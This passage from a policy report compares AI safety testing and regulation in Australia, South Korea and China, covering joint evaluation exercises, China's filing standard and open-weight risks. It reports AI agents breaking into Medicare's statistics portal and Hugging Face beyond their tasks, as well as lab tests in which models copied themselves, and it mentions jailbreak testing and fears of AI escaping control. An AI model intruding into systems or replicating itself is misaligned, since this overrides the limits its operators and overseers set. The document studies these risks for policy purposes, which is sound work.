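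The institute has little public record of testing frontier models so far. Both international exercises on the department's website took place in 2025, before the institute opened, and Australia relied on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, for one of them.

If the Australian institute made the same discovery about a pathogen, its report would go to the department and its ministers. They could pass it to the medicines regulator, the consumer regulator or the eSafety Commissioner, but none of these has clear authority over a general AI model that helps someone with biology. South Korea at least has a minister who can consult a law on frontier AI.

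### What the Medicare incident changed

On 15 July 2026, before the public knew of any incident, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national "AI Standards" and opened an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate their design (White & Case, *Australian AI Update*). The governing party's summary, *AI in Australia's interests* (Australian Labor Party, 2026), has more about energy, water and artists' rights than about dangerous models. It says the standards would "speed up approvals", which suggests that ministers were thinking about data centres.

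The intrusion into the statistics portal, part of the Medicare health insurance system, had already happened by then, but nobody in Australia knew. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the agent got in on 18 June while looking for figures on medicine spending, and that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and took another 30 days to tell the government. Stone argues that the company was responsible for giving notice once it knew, whatever it had intended its software to do.

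OpenAI reported the incident to Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal. Companies normally notify the owner of a system they have accidentally broken into, and no rule required OpenAI to inform anyone else. Emails and texts released later show further delays and some anxiety inside the government (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). OpenAI admitted to a parliamentary inquiry in October that its first responses "fell short", according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

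The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that Australia's procedures worked well against malicious hackers but were not designed to recognise something this new. Technical staff were dealing with a security incident and were unsure how unusual it was, so the rest of the government was slow to consider what it meant for policy.

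This second finding is more useful for other countries. A reporting duty would have shortened the 30 days. Under California's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 26 August if the incident had met the state's narrow definition. But the Australian government would have received the report before it knew who should read it.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a frontier AI law, with a new regulator to enforce it. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, or face significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator,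 frontier model security obligations*).

The policy has changed by more than the review asked for, since its third recommendation was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. In some ways the plan is stronger than the abandoned guardrails, because it has a dedicated regulator and covers development as well as release. It is also much narrower, because it leaves out high-risk uses by ordinary businesses. Labour promised roughly the same division in Britain in 2024 but has not delivered it.

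In mid-November the plan still had no timetable and no criteria for which companies it would cover. It would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia, so it should cover a repeat of the June incident, since OpenAI does business there. It might not cover a developer with no Australian customers, such as a research laboratory, whose agent gets into an Australian system from abroad.

The government also has to decide what becomes of the institute. It could test models for the regulator, so that its results would for the first time go to a body able to act on them, or the regulator could hire its own testers. The review also leaves ministers with two aims that could conflict. It calls for strong penalties for harmful conduct, but also for attracting frontier companies' research and safety work to Australia and exchanging staff with them to gain influence. Although a company with offices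 in Sydney is easier to fine, a government that has worked hard to bring it there may be reluctant to do so.

### Testing together

Institutes this small cannot build every test themselves, so they share the work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has run three joint exercises.

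The 2024 pilot tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, whether it invented facts when summarising a text, and its performance in several languages. This model has almost the same number of parameters and training tokens as the 400-billion-parameter example, so it falls under none of Korea's safety duties. Members ran tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and documented their methods to see how differences in method affected the results. The lessons were mostly about procedure, which matters because two institutes can't safely rely on each other's work until they can get the same score from the same model.

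The next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested safeguards in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the work, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists South Korea and Australia among the contributors. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Korean, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI model's grades sometimes differed from the human grades.

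The size of the exercise limits how fine a difference it could find. If a model responds safely to a share *p*₁ of prompts in one language and *p*₂ in another, with *n* prompts in each, the smallest gap that testers can distinguish from chance at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

With roughly 600 prompts per language, the margin of error is about three percentage points for a language in which the model is safe 95 per cent of the time. For a single type of harm, with about 120 prompts, it is seven points. The exercise could therefore find a language in which the safeguards were plainly weak, but a small difference between languages on jailbreaks alone might be due to chance.

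In this kind of testing, a small institute can offer a large one expertise it lacks. AISI has few people who can judge whether an answer in Korean is dangerous or merely odd. Safeguards that are weak in Korean are also a risk outside Korea, because an attacker anywhere can exploit them and translate the answer.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security as its subjects. Agents take many steps and use tools, so their scores depend on choices such as how many steps the testers allow. The members, whose work the AI Security Institute also describes, focused on how to run such tests and made little attempt to rank the models. Cyber security is the subject closest to catastrophic risk. Only three members ran those tests, according to the European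 Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and probably few others had the staff to do so.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the network's mandate changed too. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, AISI describes the new focus as the science behind evaluation, which would support both trust and adoption.

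The new name is arguably more accurate, because the network's exercises had been about methods from the beginning. A cynic could still see the change as a retreat, since a network that includes Washington did have political reasons to avoid the word. In 2026 the members met in Seoul, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* records, and published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance starts with how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose tests to match. A new institute in Canberra can use that advice immediately instead of spending a year learning it.

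The network cannot give its members access to unreleased models. Llama 3.1 had been public for four months when the pilot results appeared. AISI gets early access to models under its own agreements with developers, which do not oblige them to give Korean or Australian testers the same access. Membership did not protect even Britain's early access in September 2026, although the United States is also a member.

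Small institutes can still do valuable work on released models. For example, they can test open-weight models and warn their own hospitals and banks about tools that criminals already have. But they will learn of a new danger before a model's release only if the developer or a larger ally tells them.

In August, South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that American export controls on frontier models could return at any time, citing the June order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha wants Korea to keep building its own models. The state supplies chips to developers in its national model project, so it could require them to let the institute test their models before release, without amending the AI Basic Act. That would give the institute's testers early access to models like A.X K1, though these are far less capable than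 the models that worry the testers most.

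## China: mandatory testing before release, centred on content

Since August 2023, China has required companies to test their chatbots and clear them with a regulator before offering them to the Chinese public. Australia has only promised such a requirement. China's tests mostly measure whether the answers are politically and socially acceptable, so a chatbot can pass without anyone finding out how much it could help a hacker or someone trying to make a pathogen.

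### How a chatbot gets approved

The rules come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023. A draft from that April would have required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. Article 17 of the final version requires one only from services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, that covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

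The company first tests its own service and sends the results to a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials there can question the chatbot themselves, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The process works much like a licence because the company has to wait for acceptance, although the Chinese term for it translates as "filing". The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

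Filing depends on who can use a service and has no compute threshold. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to Zhou Li's essay *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026). To reach the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, it would need this many training tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴

That is 160 trillion, nearly 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3 used. The American state laws would probably not cover Kimi K3, whereas a public chatbot built on it must be filed in China. But a company that uses a model only for its own research does not have to file, so China's rules would not have covered a prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

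### Two thousand questions and a 90 per cent pass mark

The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) sets out the test procedure and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing system, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approved. Under the standard, the company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests the model on random samples from them.

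| What the test measures | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

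People must also check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent of those items must be acceptable.

The first eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics therefore can't pass, so companies have to train their chatbots to give acceptable answers.

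The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A tester could put a question about pathogens under terrorism or national security, but it would have little effect on the result. The question bank needs only 50 questions on terrorism, so a random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 and answered every other question safely would score 97.5 per cent, and it could fail four categories of that size completely and still pass.

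An average is a reasonable measure for insults and factual errors, which each do a little harm, but a poor one for dangers where a single useful answer might be enough to cause catastrophe.

The test also measures how a model normally responds, whereas AISI's capability tests are designed to find the most it can do. The Chinese standard requires companies to watch for malicious inputs, but sets no minimum time that safeguards must withstand an expert's attacks. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and its models did badly in CAISI's jailbreak test five weeks before the standard took effect.

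In the earlier example of a developer whose finished model could help a novice make a pathogen, the CAC would be in a much stronger position than any British regulator because it could refuse to accept the filing. But the standard would not have required the developer to run the test that revealed the danger.

### How catastrophic risk entered official documents

Official interest in these dangers has grown quickly since 2024, though most of the documents expressing it place no duties on developers. In July that year, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public dangers such as pandemics. In September, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and suggested responses.

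The government's revised emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. That April, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Such planning can matter even without new powers over developers, as Australia's slow response to the Medicare breach showed.

The committee revised its framework on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment considered the new version a significant evolution because it covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and includes a system for grading risks. Compliance Week reports that the framework grades AI systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them, lists loss of control as a risk, and recommends circuit breakers under human authority.

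Legislators then amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on AI, which has been in force since January 2026. The clause commits the state to support research and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no new duties.

A third version of the framework came out on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and one of the CAC's technical centres helped write the framework. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its speed and direction might escape human control. AISI's directors gave Burnham a similar warning eleven weeks later. The Chinese framework also has a long appendix on managing AI agents, but its principles still put innovation first.

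All three versions are guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the latest one a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. That could give it some force in practice, since a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to follow its advice.

### The statements of 2026

Binding rules may follow, as the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised on 31 July to speed up work on an AI law (TMTPost, 2026). According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, promised on 3 November that safety standards would cover the whole life cycle of an AI system. Wang also wanted developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under looser rules, would be used to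 ease the burden.

The phrase "whole life cycle" matters because the filing rules cover only public services. If the new standards also applied to training and internal use, they would include stages that nearly every other country's rules do not cover. Wang gave no date for a draft law and did not say which dangers the standards would address.

The boldest statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with people's during an intelligence explosion and might threaten human survival. A July article on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), was more balanced. It discussed the Hugging Face hack at length but also quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that fears of an AI takeover are mostly projection.

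The warning in the November essay takes up only one sentence, and far more of the text deals with poorer countries' lack of AI and with American export controls. But *Qiushi* would not print such a sentence casually, and officials who want stricter tests can now quote it.

### An association instead of a laboratory

China has no national equivalent of AISI. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

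Its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research centres under the industry ministry. It uses Tsinghua's address and phone number. One of the ministry's centres, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suspect it may be there to advocate for economic growth.

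The leading figures take catastrophic risk seriously. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. They probably have better access to their country's leaders than most AI scientists elsewhere.

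Forming a network let the government avoid favouring one institution. A single laboratory like AISI has its own testers and can give ministers one assessment of a model. Several of the association's members also test models, but each uses its own methods, and Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear. If the Shanghai laboratory thought a model was dangerous and the Beijing academy disagreed, the association would have no obvious way to resolve the disagreement.

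The association's influence was uncertain from the beginning. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* argued that it brought together leading experts but faced obstacles to gaining the influence it sought. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped found in Shanghai in 2026, may also take over some of the association's diplomatic work.

### What Chinese testers have found

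A few Chinese groups have published tests for catastrophic risk. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University told two open-weight models to copy themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced a working copy in 90 per cent of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in half of them. The copies ran on the same machine, so the test did not cover the harder steps in AISI's RepliBench, such as obtaining computing power.

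In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested models in seven areas. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line in hacking. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. These results are now too old to be much of a guide to current models, especially in hacking.

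A large state-affiliated think tank later tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. It made that ranking before the incidents of summer 2026, and the *Qiushi* essay suggests that some officials have since become more worried.

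China has published nothing comparable to AISI's results on Zero Energy. Government testers may have done similar work in secret, as the NSA does in the United States.

### Open weights

Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, three of China's strongest models, are all open-weight. Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in software, and beat Mythos 5. This one benchmark does not show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking overall. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, while the American government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 in June.

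If the CAC later decided that a model was dangerous, it could order the company to close its chatbot in China, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones, according to research cited by ifeng. The standard does require companies to send safety updates to models running on customers' devices, which works for a phone with an official app but not for a server run by someone who downloaded the weights independently.

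The standard tests the model's raw answers, before any outside filter changes them, so some of the safety training stays in the weights when they are shared. However, a user with modest skill can remove it with further training.

Developers reasonably defend open models by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and deploy them to protect networks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Wang also said that a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international security incident, according to Eastmoney (2026). But attackers get the same models on the same day, and AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which leaves defenders little time.

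### Could China test for catastrophe quickly?

Compliance Week argues that regulators could extend the filing system from content to dangerous capabilities without any new legal theory. They would need only new standards defining what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must file. They could ask about hacking and autonomous abilities, require another review after retraining, and attach access conditions to a model's registration. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists that suggest some political will.

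China has moved quickly before, taking the 2023 measures from draft to final text in three months. The test standard took longer, with 21 months between the first technical document and the standard taking effect, though companies could use the early version in the meantime. Companies already have to update their test questions every month, so officials could probably add some about pathogens within weeks.

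Writing the questions is easier than running the tests, however. AISI needed years and a large technical staff to build its cyber ranges, and uplift trials in biology are slow for everyone. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, admitted in September that China urgently needed regular specialist tests of how well models' guardrails work (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). If guardrail testing is still incomplete, testing for hidden capabilities is probably further behind.

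China has this expertise, mostly outside the regulator. Pan Xudong and Yang Min, two of the Fudan study's authors, also helped draft the national standard. The government would have to bring such people together with officials who can stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither China nor the United States has yet combined technical testing with national-security authority in one structure.

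Independence is a harder problem. The CAC has little to fear from any company, so it could resist developers better than most Western regulators could. Pressure would more likely come from the government, which wants Chinese models to catch up with American ones. Several of the likely testers also build models or answer to the industry ministry. The American translators of the standard doubted that China could enforce even its stricter content rules, given the "cutthroat competition" between developers.

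I think the optimists are right that China could legally require a capability test for public chatbots within a year, but they are too hopeful about the testing. The first versions would probably be crude, and even a good test would come too late for a model that a company was already using internally, or whose weights it had published before filing. To cover those cases, the government would have to review models earlier, and the promised AI law is the most obvious place to require that.
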